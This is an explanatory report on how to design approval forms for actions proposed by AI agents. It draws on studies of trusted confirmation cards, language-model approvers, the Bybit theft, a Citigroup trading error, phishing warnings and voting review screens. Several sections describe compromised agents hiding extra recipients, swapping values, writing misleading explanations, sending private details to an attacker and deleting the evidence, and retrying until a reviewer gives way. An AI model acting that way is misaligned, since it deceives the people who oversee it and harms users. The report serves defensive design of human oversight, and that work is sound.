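The label-based confirmation barely improved on having no confirmation. The reviewer in these tests was a simple program that refused every action the card marked as high-risk. The tests therefore show that the software detected the attacks, but not how many a person would refuse after seeing the same card. The software marks an action as high-risk if the user never mentioned the recipient or amount, or asked only for information. It checks this by matching text, so a user who refers to a recipient in other words could trigger a needless warning.

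### Rules for drawing the card

A form can mislead even when software copies the action's values onto it, because the agent chose many of those values. Kodathala and colleagues tested form prompts in the Model Context Protocol, which pass along whatever message the requesting server supplies. Two payments, one of 10 and one of 10,000 to a different account, produced identical prompts, and both went through after the user accepted. Under the protocol's specification, developers are already supposed to use a different mode for sensitive requests.

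ASU's card follows rules meant to prevent such confusion:

| Rule | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Show each value's type and put the value in quotation marks | Two different actions could produce the same card |
| List every recipient, account, web address and file path in the title | An extra recipient could sit unnoticed in a minor field |
| Make invisible and unusual characters visible, and flag them | Text could look blank or appear in a different order |
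| Cap long values, with a warning and a control to expand them | Padding could push the harmful part out of view |
| Keep names chosen by the agent in a separate section, each with a fixed prefix | An argument's name could pass for one of the form's own labels |
| Collapse the agent's explanation and mark it untrusted | A false account could look like part of the record |

The card also flags commands that contain code to run immediately.

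These rules make the card accurately describe the call, but some critical facts are not in the call. In the payment to Harrow Paper, the date the account changed and the source of the confirming telephone number are in the company's records, so trusted software should look them up there instead of taking them from the agent. If no independent source exists, the form should show where the value came from. For example, ASU's card labels the agent's claim that the user requested an action as asserted by the agent and not verified.

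In the invoice example, a trusted card would still not reveal the raw rows in the attachment, because trusted rendering prevents false fields but does not add missing ones.

### How automated approvers did with the card

In the main test of ASU's card, 15 language models from nine vendors acted as approvers. The researchers wrote 23 requests that deserved refusal and 11 harmless ones. They showed each request as the agent's narration alone, as the trusted card with the agent's explanation, and as the card alone. The models refused 30% of the bad requests when they saw only the narration and 98% when they saw the card with the explanation. Every model improved, and the weakest went from 13% to 90%.

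That is a fall in the unsafe approval rate from about 70% to 2%. With the card, the models also approved fewer harmless requests, 84% instead of 100%. Most of those refusals came from a flaw in the test materials, which used placeholder text instead of real message bodies. The card displayed the placeholder, and models objected that the agent was about to send it instead of a report. They cited the placeholder in 88 of their 103 refusals of harmless requests. Without those 88, the refusal rate for harmless requests would have been about 2%. The flaw cannot explain the improvement on bad requests, since models using the card would still have caught 92% of them if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss. It does show that message bodies and attachments need to appear in a form the approver recognises.

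The card helped most when the narration left out the decisive fact. The models caught none of the requests with a hidden extra recipient when they read the narration, but caught all of them when they read the card. When the narration repeated a suspicious web address, they caught 96% from the narration alone. The models did worst with the card on requests where a plausible value had visibly replaced the right one, catching 88%. To catch those, the approver has to compare the value with what the user asked for.

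No people took part in this study. The results for language models apply to automated approvers, which some agents already use, but do not show how often a person would catch the same attacks. People are likely to skip fields that a model reads in full. In the four-interface experiment, adding the exact arguments made a much smaller difference to volunteers. That experiment tested harmful combinations of steps rather than false descriptions, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they suggest caution about expecting a similar gain from people.

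Kodathala and colleagues also ran simulations with simple programs in place of human reviewers. One program read only the prominent fields and missed differences at assumed rates, such as 20% for a changed name in an email address. When the form showed only the payee and amount, the two facts that European payment law requires, 20% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6% with the full card. An email can do harm through its body or an extra recipient, and the shorter form showed neither. The numbers depend on the assumed miss rates, but a form designed for payments will leave out critical fields of other actions.

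A truthful card also doesn't stop an agent from asking repeatedly. Even with limits on repeated requests, agents that kept trying got a bad action past this simulated reviewer 45% to 60% of the time.

### Whether to keep the agent's explanation

An explanation can help a reviewer understand why an unfamiliar but legitimate action is necessary, though it can also lead them to ignore the trusted fields beside it. The researchers tested this risk on 609 pairs of a user's task and an attack from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents. In each, the agent described the user's task while requesting the attacker's action. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against two simulated approvers.

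| What the form showed | Approver that compares the form with the task | Approver that trusts the agent's text |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's description only | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Trusted card with the explanation | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Trusted card without the explanation | 0.03 | 0.05 |

For the trusting approver, the card was no better than narration until the researchers removed the explanation. This is largely because they programmed the approver to decide from the agent's text whenever the form includes any. The simulation also doesn't account for the explanation box starting out collapsed. It therefore shows how much damage the box could do if reviewers behaved this way, but not how many do.

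The language models did not behave this way. Removing the explanation had no measurable effect, changing at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model. Kodathala and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a 2025 poster by Za and colleagues, in which agents' justifications made AI monitors more likely to approve actions that broke policy. A card with trustworthy facts may explain the different results.

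When human reviewers can judge the action from the trusted fields alone, the safer default is to keep the agent's explanation in a log and off the form. If they need a reason to understand the request, the explanation can go in a collapsed box labelled as the agent's own words, and testing can show whether people rely on it too much. In either case, the title and summary should come from trusted software, because many reviewers will read nothing else.

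### The Bybit theft

ASU's use of a separate phone made no measurable difference in the experiments, where a trusted card on the agent's own computer worked equally well. But the experiments never simulated an attacker who controlled the display, as attackers did in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record.

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. The FBI (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the funds in a wallet that required several people, called signers, to approve each transaction. The wallet's software came from the company Safe. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports the findings of Sygnia, a security firm that investigated. The attackers seem to have taken over a Safe developer's computer and used it to insert code aimed specifically at Bybit's signers.

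Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers thought they were approving a routine transfer from Bybit's offline storage to its online wallet. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said they all saw the correct address on the screen (Blockworks, *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe's transaction security*). According to an analysis by the security company Trail of Bits, the transaction they actually signed replaced the code controlling the wallet and gave the attackers control of it (*How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, 2025).

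Requiring several signers did not help, because they all relied on the same altered interface. If three reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of missing a problem, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). When they all read the same false screen, their errors are not independent, and a third reviewer may add almost nothing. The errors of the three reviewers at Citibank were not independent either.

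The signers did have a second display, on their hardware wallets, which are small devices that hold signing keys and show the data before signing it. An investigator quoted by Communications of the ACM said that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. But *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*, a proposal written soon after the theft, argues that the device displayed the data correctly but in a form people couldn't read. Trail of Bits also notes that such devices don't show the full meaning of what they sign. The signers would have needed another tool to make a useful check. Trail of Bits recommends computing the transaction's digest on a separate, secure computer and comparing it with the one on the device. It acknowledges that parts of its account of Bybit's practices are extrapolation.

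In the theft, one display was readable but false, and another was accurate but unreadable. An approval form has to be both accurate and readable. The proof for ASU has a similar weakness because it assumes that the page shows the real action. A passkey does not display what it signs, so an attacker who controlled the gateway's page could show the user one action and have the phone sign another.

### Making a signed transaction readable

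Work to make the display readable had begun before the theft. The hardware wallet maker Ledger introduced a readable format in 2023, according to its *Clear Signing*. A draft standard for Ethereum, the blockchain network that held the stolen funds, followed in 2024. In May 2026, a group that included wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched it as an open standard intended to end "blind signing", in which people approve transactions they cannot interpret. Bruikman's *Clear Signing* (2026) names the Bybit theft as one of the losses to which blind signing contributed.

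The draft standard *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate file to specify how a wallet should display a particular program's transactions. For example, the raw data for a transfer might hold the number 250000000 and a long address. The wallet uses the file to label the action "Send", convert the number to 250 units of the right currency and replace the address with a trusted name if one exists. The file lists the programs it applies to, and the wallet must check for a match before using its labels.

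The standard also allows one-sentence summaries built from a template, such as "Send {value} to {to}", which the wallet fills in from the transaction. A template may use only fields that are always visible, and if any value is unavailable, the wallet must show the general label instead. The same method would suit an agent's approval form, since it produces a readable sentence without letting the agent write it.

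A readable display can still be false if the file is wrong. Anyone can contribute files to the shared registry. Independent reviewers vouch for their accuracy, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. In *EIP-7730*, a discussion of the standard, one participant argues that a wallet should distinguish between a file withdrawn as malicious and one that nobody has vouched for. Otherwise, a user might mistake a known danger for an unfamiliar program.

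*Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions* proposes a stricter link, in which the user signs the readable description together with the data. The receiving program then generates its own description from the data and rejects the transaction if the signature doesn't match. A compromised interface could still show a false description, but the program would reject the resulting approval. The method requires extra computation for every transaction, and one critic in the replies pointed out that a fake program could come with an equally convincing description. It protects people who already have reason to trust the program they are using.

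The proposal also warns about completeness. It shows a hardware wallet displaying the 54th field of a transaction for the user to check, with more still to come. Hardly anyone will read all the fields, even if every one is accurate.

Another approach is to check a transaction's outcome. In *EIP-7906*, Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues (2025) propose letting a program on the network inspect the changes a transaction has made, including those to balances and code, and reject the transaction if they break a set condition. In October 2026 the Ethereum Foundation said it was exploring such checks alongside readable signing. Requiring the wallet's controlling code to stay the same could in principle have stopped the transaction that Bybit's signers approved, whatever their screens showed.

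## Deciding where each fact goes on the screen

Even a true and relevant fact has to be placed where the reviewer will look. The designer chooses whether to put it on the first visible screen or further down, at the top of the form or beside the Approve button, in plain view or behind an expand control, and on the form or in another window. Each extra step to reach a fact adds effort, which in the SEEV model makes the reviewer less likely to look at it.

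No published experiment appears to have changed only the position of one fact on an approval form. Hossain and colleagues varied which facts reviewers saw and how the form organised them, but not their position. The closest controlled evidence comes from email warnings and cookie notices, and the most detailed case from a bank's trading desk.

### The first screen and what lies below it

Scrolling takes little effort, but reviewers need a reason to do it. In web surveys, people choose answers at the start of a list more often when they have to scroll to see the rest. Choosing a survey answer is a different task from spotting a danger, but both require seeing the text.

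On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets in London approved a huge mistaken order after seeing only the first screen of a long list of warnings. The firm is part of the same group as the bank that made the Revlon payment. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated, and each described what happened in a *Final Notice* (2024).

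The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset risk from a client's order. The tool for calculating how much of each share to sell was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the order system. The system had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader entered 58 million in the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 sell orders worth $444 billion in total.

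The trader checked the size in a field that normally shows the basket's value. The price feed behind it was down, and the software had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings in a single list. Only 18 lines were visible, and the trader would have had to scroll to see the other 693, 18 at a time. Some warnings were for hard blocks, which traders cannot override, and the rest were for soft blocks, which they can dismiss. The buttons were "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling through the list, and the software allowed it.

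The hard blocks removed 58 orders. The trader then clicked OK on a second pop-up, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", which showed the number of remaining orders and their total value, about $196 billion.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken basket in the order system | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Confirmed by the trader | 291 | $196 billion |
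| Refused by the trading algorithm | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for sale during the day | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |

The trader discovered the error at 09:07 on a different system, which showed the overall risk on the trading book. The trader expected a positive position of just over $1 billion but saw a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. By the time the trader cancelled the orders at 09:10, the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The firm lost $48 million.

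The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in total. Both fines include a 30% discount for settling and cover wider failures in the firm's trading controls as well as the pop-up.

In their notices, the PRA and FCA agree on the main sums but sometimes count different things. The PRA reports that 65 of the 711 warnings were hard blocks, while the FCA reports 58 blocked orders. One hard limit applied to an order's value and another to its number of shares, so a single order could trigger two warnings. Seven orders that broke both limits would explain the difference. The FCA also says controls stopped $255 billion before selling began, a figure that includes the $248 billion removed by the hard blocks and the $7 billion refused by the trading algorithm.

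### Why a better position would not have been enough

The most relevant warning came from a soft block that applied to any basket worth more than $100 million. The PRA found that this warning was at the bottom of the list, about 40 screens down. Moving it to the top would still not have shown the trader the total, because the price feed was down and the warning stated only that the software could not find the value.

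The list also does not seem to have put the most serious warnings first, since a warning about the whole basket came after hundreds about single orders. The PRA describes a similar weakness in another of the firm's systems, which did not rank alerts by size when a trade went wrong in 2018. Better ordering might have helped in 2022, because the list contained strong evidence of a mistake. Many of the soft warnings concerned single orders above $50 million, and two such orders would exceed the $58 million intended for the whole basket. Some of the 18 visible lines may have included this clue, but the trader would still have had to work out what it meant.

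Mixing hard and soft blocks made the evidence harder to find. A warning that one order exceeded $2 billion should have been decisive, but the list mixed 65 hard-block warnings with 646 soft ones. Both kinds also shared a button, so when the trader overrode the soft warnings, the software dropped the blocked orders and let the others proceed. The fact that 58 orders had broken a hard limit was a sign that the whole basket might be wrong. The software could have shown this in a separate message and prevented the trader from continuing until someone had investigated.

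Both regulators identify a hard block on the basket's total value as the main safeguard against this kind of error. The firm's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have cancelled the entire basket, whether or not the trader noticed the error. The firm added it there 11 days after the error and lowered the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million.

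The final confirmation is the strongest evidence that position alone does not explain the loss. It showed the true total of the remaining orders, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader still approved it. Neither notice explains why. The trader had already seen the expected number in the faulty field, and warnings were common on the desk. After a smaller error there in November 2020, a trader said the limit-warning pop-up appeared frequently.

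An approval form for a batch of payments should block implausible totals and show the total on the first screen for batches that pass. The FCA criticised the firm for letting traders override warnings without scrolling through them. Disabling the Approve button until the reviewer reaches the end of the list would not prove that they had read it, and 711 warnings would take about 40 screens of scrolling.

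### Top of the form or beside the button

A reviewer who reads a fact at the top of a long form must remember it or look back when deciding at the bottom. Placing the fact beside the Approve button removes that effort, but a reviewer who starts at the top may not see it until they have read everything else.

In *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*, Petelka, Zou and Schaub (2019) tested a similar choice about where to put phishing warnings. They divided 701 people among seven versions of an email program and asked them to check whether the links worked in ten emails, three of which contained phishing links. One version had a warning banner at the top of the email, modelled on Gmail's, four had a warning next to the link, one had a browser warning, and one had no warning.

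People clicked phishing links less often when the warning was next to the link than when it was in a banner. The most effective warnings also disabled the original link, so anyone who wanted to continue had to click the real address inside the warning. Warnings that appeared only when the pointer was over the link worked about as well as those that were always visible.

Petelka and colleagues attribute the advantage of link warnings over the banner to placement, but the content also differed. The warnings next to the link showed its true destination under the heading "Fake Website, Don't Click!", while banners like Gmail's usually give more general advice. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the more specific wording.

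Warnings at the top can also work well. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports a large field study with simulated phishing emails. The group without warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for the group with a short warning at the top of the email and 1,289 for the group with a detailed one. This suggests that having a warning may matter more than where it is placed, though the study did not compare positions.

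In an email, the link is both the suspicious item and the thing the person clicks, but on an approval form, the suspicious item might be a bank account number and the harmful click is on Approve. The experiment by Petelka and colleagues therefore cannot show whether a warning about the account belongs next to the number or next to the button.

On a short form, a warning can be close to both the account number and the approval button. On a longer one, the designer could keep the warning next to the account number and repeat the main facts in the button's label, for example "Pay €18,400 to new account". This takes little space, but it is unclear whether reviewers would read a label more carefully than a field.

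### In plain view or behind an expand control

Reviewers see a field in a collapsed panel only if they open the panel. If they open it for one request in ten, they can catch at most a tenth of the bad requests that they need that field to identify, unless something on the visible form prompts them to look in those cases.

Cookie notices, which ask website visitors to consent to tracking, show how much an extra step can matter. In an experiment reported in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), removing the "reject all" button from the notice's first page raised the probability of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed controls on the first page reduced consent by 8–20%, according to the review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023).

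Both changes affected the options people could choose, not the facts they needed to read, so the clearest lesson for an approval form is that Refuse should be on the same screen as Approve. If reviewers must open a menu to refuse, some may approve simply because it is easier.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a smaller design study, looked at information rather than options. It describes an interface that alerts users when a chatbot uses manipulative tactics. Participants engaged less with the alerts when opening them took more effort. They preferred seeing the manipulative words highlighted in the original message to rereading the message in a separate view. The final design had one mandatory alert, followed by optional explanations.

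When the evidence for a critical fact is inside a closed panel, the panel's label can still state the fact. A reviewer who reads "Bank account changed 3 days ago: view email" knows what happened and what the panel contains, whereas the label "Details" gives them no reason to open it.

### On the form or in another window

Checking another window takes the most effort, because the reviewer has to find it, remember what the form showed and compare the two. People who supervise agents that operate websites have to do this constantly, since they must follow both the agent's plan and the page it is using.

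Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied how people supervise an AI agent on 16 websites built for the study. Each website contained one dark pattern, a design that steers people into choices they may not want, such as a box already ticked to share their data. The 22 participants each completed eight tasks alone. For another eight tasks, they watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. One panel showed the agent's written plan and another showed its actions. Participants could pause the recording, approve by letting it continue, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

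In 10 of the 16 tasks, participants avoided the dark pattern more often when supervising than when working alone. They avoided it equally often in four tasks and less often in two. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 tasks, which matches their results only if the four ties count as improvements. But participants seem to have noticed dark patterns less when supervising. They reported no awareness of one in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of those they did alone. With only 176 tasks in each condition, that difference could be due to chance.

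Supervisors could avoid a dark pattern without noticing it, because they often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. Operator also avoided 11 of the 16 patterns when Tang and colleagues tested it alone, and it stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five cases most resemble an approval gate, and between 25% and 82% of supervisors avoided the pattern in them, depending on the case.

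In interviews, participants described how supervising the agent had narrowed their attention. Four had looked only at the product the agent selected and missed manipulative claims about other products. Two had checked only the browser tab the agent opened. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the panels, often missing actions because the page changed too quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made its choices.

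Tang and colleagues recommend showing the agent's reasoning and actions on the web page itself, with the relevant places highlighted, instead of in a second panel. The study was small, and participants watched recordings with no real money or data at stake, but it suggests that an approval form should repeat critical facts from elsewhere on the page. If the agent is about to submit an order with a pre-ticked subscription box, the form should list the subscription, because a reviewer following the agent's choice of product may never look at the box.

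When evidence is too long to copy onto the form, a direct link can make it easier to find. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants asked for easier ways to reach the full record of an agent's steps and the websites shown in its screenshots. These requests are not evidence that links would help people catch more errors.

Designers sometimes add a second screen, on a trusted device, because an attacker may control the first. But reviewers may not check the second screen properly, as happened at Bybit. It is safer to put the complete form and its buttons on the trusted device, so that the reviewer doesn't have to compare two screens.

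### Small screens and long values

A form that fits on a laptop screen may need several screens on a phone. This is especially risky if the Approve button stays fixed at the bottom of the phone's display, because the reviewer can approve without scrolling, as the trader did. The designer should plan the first screen for the smallest device reviewers use. The buttons can follow the last critical field instead of floating over the form, although reviewers may still scroll past a field without reading it.

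Layout can affect whether people finish a form. CBS, the Dutch national statistics office, found that the share of smartphone users who abandoned its household surveys fell from about 37% to 8% between 2017 and 2021, as it gradually introduced a more phone-friendly layout with buttons and no horizontal scrolling. Other changes may have contributed, and completing a survey is different from noticing a problem. But horizontal scrolling is easy to avoid, and on an approval form it could hide the end of an account number or address.

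When a form shortens a long value, it may cut the critical part. Suppose an agent is about to send an invoice to accounts@harrowpaper.com.example.net. If the form cuts the address after 24 characters, the reviewer sees accounts@harrowpaper.com, which looks like the supplier's address. The end of the domain (the part after the @ sign) determines who controls the address, so the form should continue the address on a second line.

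Petelka and colleagues showed only the domain of web addresses in their warnings, citing earlier research in which this helped people identify phishing links. The domain is enough when people only need to know whose site it is, but the rest of the address can also matter, such as when it identifies which file an agent will download. Bank account numbers should appear in full, because a thief's account number could match the supplier's in whichever digits a shortened version shows.

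Facts that appear only on hover also work poorly on phones, which usually have no pointer. In the phishing experiment, warnings that were always visible worked about as well as those shown on hover, so designers may lose little by showing these facts all the time.

### One payment form before and after

Suppose the company uses its first version of the form for the €18,400 payment to Harrow Paper. On a phone, the form opens with the heading "Approve action?", followed by the agent's explanation, the tool's name and a request number. The payee and amount are at the bottom of the first screen, just above a fixed Approve button. The next screen shows only the first ten characters of the account number. Below that, a panel labelled "Details" contains the date the account changed and the record of the telephone call that confirmed the change. The Refuse option is in a menu in the top corner.

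On this form, approving takes one tap and refusing takes two. To find out where the confirming telephone number came from, the reviewer has to scroll and tap, and nothing on the first screen indicates that they should check.

In the revised version, the first line reads "Pay €18,400 to Harrow Paper". The full account number is underneath, on two lines if necessary, followed by "Replaced the previous account 3 days ago". The next line gives the name of the employee who confirmed the change, the date of the call and the source of the phone number ("on file since 2020"). Refuse and Approve are side by side directly below, with Approve labelled "Pay €18,400 to new account". The due date comes after the buttons, along with links to the invoice and the email that announced the change. The agent's explanation, the tool's name and the request number are in the log.

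All four critical fields are now on the first screen, and refusing takes no more taps than approving. The designer should check the layout with the longest supplier name in the company's records and with the phone's text enlarged. If the fields and buttons no longer fit on one screen, the buttons should move down, with the record of the telephone call still above them.

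## Making the risky fact stand out

On the revised form for Harrow Paper, only the label on the Approve button singles out the new bank account. A reviewer who is skimming may recognise the payee, accept the amount and miss the bank account, the most important line. Emphasis makes an item look different from its surroundings, so people are more likely to see it. In the SEEV model, emphasis raises a field's salience, and a designer can often add it without moving the field.

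### Ways to emphasise a field

| Means | Example on the Harrow Paper form | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Print "Pay €18,400 to Harrow Paper" in larger type | Can push another field off a phone's first screen |
| Contrast | Print the account-change line in black and the due date in grey | Makes the grey text harder to read when someone needs it |
| Colour | Put an amber band behind the account-change line | Some reviewers cannot tell certain colours apart, so the line also needs words or a symbol |
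| Isolation | Leave blank space around the account-change line | Can separate a fact from the value it describes |
| Marking a change | Show the old account number above the new one | Needs a trustworthy record of the old value |
| Motion | Make the account-change line flash once | Distracts from the text around it |
| Interruption | Open a dialog about the new account before accepting an approval | Delays the reviewer even when the change is genuine |

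An item stands out only if the items around it don't. Suppose, using invented weights, that each plain line on a six-line form attracts one unit of attention and each highlighted line attracts four. A single highlighted line then gets four of the nine units, or 44%. If the designer highlights three lines, each gets four of fifteen units, or 27%. If all six are highlighted, each gets a sixth of the attention, the same as if none were.

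The first highlight also reduces each plain line's share from 17% to 11%, so emphasising the bank account takes some attention away from the amount.

### Salience should follow importance

Eisma and colleagues endorse an earlier rule that displays should match salience to value. The more important an event is, the more strongly the display should draw the eye to it. In their experiment, students pressed a key whenever a pointer on one of six dials crossed a line. The experiment tested how much salience contributes when people can also learn where to look.

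Some pointers moved faster and crossed the line more often, so their dials needed to be checked more often. John Senders, who ran the original experiments in the 1950s and 1960s, argued that people learn how quickly each dial changes and divide their attention accordingly. In SEEV's terms, that is expectancy. But people might also notice a fast pointer out of the corner of the eye, which would be salience.

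When the researchers hid everything except the area around where a student was looking, students could still learn which dials were fast but could no longer see movement elsewhere. They detected 31.1% of crossings, down from 46.8%. The link between a dial's speed and how often students looked at it became about a fifth as strong.

The experiment probably understates the effect of expectancy. Each trial lasted one minute, and the dials changed places between trials, so the students had little time to learn, whereas Senders had let people practise for up to 30 hours. An accounts clerk who has approved thousands of payments has much firmer expectations than these students, and may be harder to redirect with a highlight.

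The students also wrongly pressed the key about twice as often when they could see the whole screen, so some of the extra detections may have come from a greater readiness to respond. A highlight on an approval form could have the same effect, which is another reason to measure legitimate approvals as well as unsafe ones.

Movement was a useful cue in this task because the fast pointers crossed the line more often. On an approval form, the designer has to create that link by making the risky facts stand out.

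### Notices, reminders and alerts

In their study of compromised agents on a platform called HAT-Lab, Li and colleagues compared three levels of warning. Each of the 303 participants saw one level and completed three of nine tasks. After each task, the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual.

| Warning | How it appeared | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|---|
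| One-time notice | A general disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| Persistent reminder | A small icon and warning beside every response | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | A dialog after suspicious output, which the participant had to acknowledge | 25.0% |

Participants also correctly identified the attack more often with the alert (17.2%) than with the notice (2.7%). The notice failed partly because only 24% of people registered it. Even with the alert, participants noticed nothing wrong three times out of four.

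The benefit of the alert varied widely between tasks.

| Task | What the attack did | Noticed with the notice | Noticed with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Made the agent invent its citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | Inserted an odd spelling of "University" | 6.3% | 40% |
| Travel booking | Added $10 to a competitor's fare | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | Sent private details to the attacker and deleted the evidence | 9.3% | 15% |

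Li and colleagues attribute this pattern to the effort of checking. Participants can see the strange spelling by rereading the cover letter, but both prices in the fare comparison look plausible, so they have to find the true fare elsewhere to know that one is false. An alert that interrupts the reviewer should therefore also supply the information needed for the check, such as the fare from the competitor's own site.

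These results don't isolate the effect of prominence. The notice appeared once, before any task began, while the alert appeared just after the suspicious output. The alert signalled when to be suspicious, which a larger or brighter notice at the start could not have done. The researchers had also planted the attacks, whereas a real approval form would need software to recognise suspicious requests. That software would miss some bad requests and flag some harmless ones.

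The paper's text gives group sizes of 101, 103 and 99 for the notice, reminder and alert, but its tables give 183, 60 and 60. The sizes in the tables fit the other figures better because they reproduce the overall noticing rate of 14.1%. They also imply that about 20 people did each task with the alert. The 50%, 40% and 15% in the table above would then be ten, eight and three people, so the differences between tasks are only rough estimates. With either set of sizes, chance would not easily explain the gap between the notice and the alert, but it could explain the gap between the reminder and the alert.

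The percentages probably count tasks rather than people. The paper reports elsewhere that 85 participants, or 28%, noticed an attack, which is possible if many of them noticed only one of their three attacks.

The experiment also measured whether participants reported noticing something after the task, rather than whether they refused an action, and the researchers counted "unsure" as noticing. An alert may have made people more willing to say that something was odd, whether or not they had found the problem. Every task contained an attack, so the experiment does not show how often the alert would have made people doubt sound work.

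Participants who saw the reminder or the alert but missed the attack often said they trusted AI systems more afterwards. One said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety." In the alert group, people who missed the attack rated the experience as more pleasant than those who noticed it (4.59 against 3.96 out of 5). Li and colleagues conclude that users take a warning as a sign that the system is well protected. A permanent shield icon or a line such as "Security checks active" could have the same effect on an approval form, because it reassures reviewers without giving them anything to check.

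### Altered ballots

The review screen on many electronic voting machines is a closer parallel to an approval form. It lets voters check their choices before casting the ballot. In experiments, researchers have altered those choices to see who notices.

*The Usability of Electronic Voting Machines* (Everett, 2007) reports two experiments on whether voters notice changes made by the machine. In the first, the machine added whole contests to the review screen or removed them, and 17 of 53 voters (32%) noticed. In the second, it changed the voter's choice in one, two or eight of 27 contests, either to another candidate or to "None", and 37 of 100 noticed, although 95% said they had checked the ballot somewhat or very carefully.

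Voters noticed 29% of the time when the machine changed one contest and 44% of the time when it changed eight, a difference that could be due to chance. Whether the altered contests were at the top or the bottom also made no measurable difference. Everett concluded that voters either checked the screen or did not. If reviewers behave the same way, a form with several warning signs may be little safer than a form with one, unless something prompts the reviewer to start checking.

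In *Now Do Voters Notice Review Screen Anomalies?*, Campbell and Byrne (2009) highlighted contests without a vote in bright red-orange and added each candidate's party to the review screen. They also told voters, both beforehand and on the screen, to check its accuracy. In slides of the same title, Byrne reports that 50% of voters noticed the anomalies (95% confidence interval 40.1% to 59.9%). That is higher than Everett's 37%, but the figures come from separate experiments. The researchers also made all three changes together, so it's impossible to say how much the colour contributed.

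The type of alteration did affect detection this time. In Everett's experiment, which had no such highlighting, voters noticed a blanked vote about as often as a switched one (38% and 35%). The red-orange highlight plausibly explains the difference, because it marks a vote that the machine has deleted but leaves a vote for the wrong candidate looking normal. Empty fields are easy for software to detect, but they are only sometimes errors, and the highlight also marks contests that the voter skipped on purpose. An attacker who controls the machine also controls the highlighting.

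*Alternative Review Screen Design for Electronic Voting Systems* tested a kind of isolation in which voters confirmed each choice as they made it. This was about as effective as reviewing all the choices at the end, or doing both, but the single review at the end was the most efficient.

### Reminders to look, and something to compare

Other machines, called ballot-marking devices, print the voter's choices on paper for the voter to check and put into a scanner. For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They modified real voting machines so that every printed ballot had an error in one of its 13 contests. The 241 participants thought they were testing a new kind of voting machine.

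| What participants received | Number of people | Examined the printed ballot | Told a poll worker about the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 91 | 40% | 6.6% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 6.7% |
| A spoken reminder at check-in | 30 | 47% | 6.7% |
| After printing: a statement that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16.0% |
| After printing: a question about whether they had reviewed each selection | 31 | 39% | 12.9% |
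| A list of candidates to vote for, and the statement | 13 | 100% | 38.5% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, and the question | 21 | 95% | 85.7% |

The sign directly above the scanner told voters to check their ballots just as they were about to hand them over. It made no measurable difference, and 11 of the 30 people in that group did not notice it. Good placement is evidently not enough to make a general instruction effective.

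The statement about the official record got far more people to look at their ballots, though an observer counted two seconds of looking as an examination. It raised the error-reporting rate only to 16%. Most people in this group looked at a ballot with an error on it and said nothing. An approval form would have the same problem if its emphasis only attracted a glance.

The large improvement came when voters had a list to compare with the ballot and a poll worker asked whether they had reviewed each selection. That group had only 21 people, but the increase is too large for chance to explain. The list let voters match names instead of relying on memory. It may also have changed how they approached the task, because people following instructions might expect someone to check their work. Of the 34 people who received a list, eight voted differently from it, and only one of those eight noticed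 the error.

Everett found a similar pattern on the review screen. In the second experiment, 60% of voters given a complete list of candidates to vote for noticed the changes, compared with 18% of those who chose for themselves. She warned that official tests of voting machines, in which testers follow a script, would overestimate how many real voters catch errors. Tests of approval forms could likewise overestimate how many errors reviewers catch if participants are given the correct answers, which working reviewers don't have.

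People can make the comparison. *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, 2022) reports an experiment in which participants had to check printed ballots against the list they had used to vote. They made four errors in 1,440 contests. Ballot length, ballot format and the location of the altered contests made no difference. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) had already concluded that most voters can detect changes but most do not check for them.

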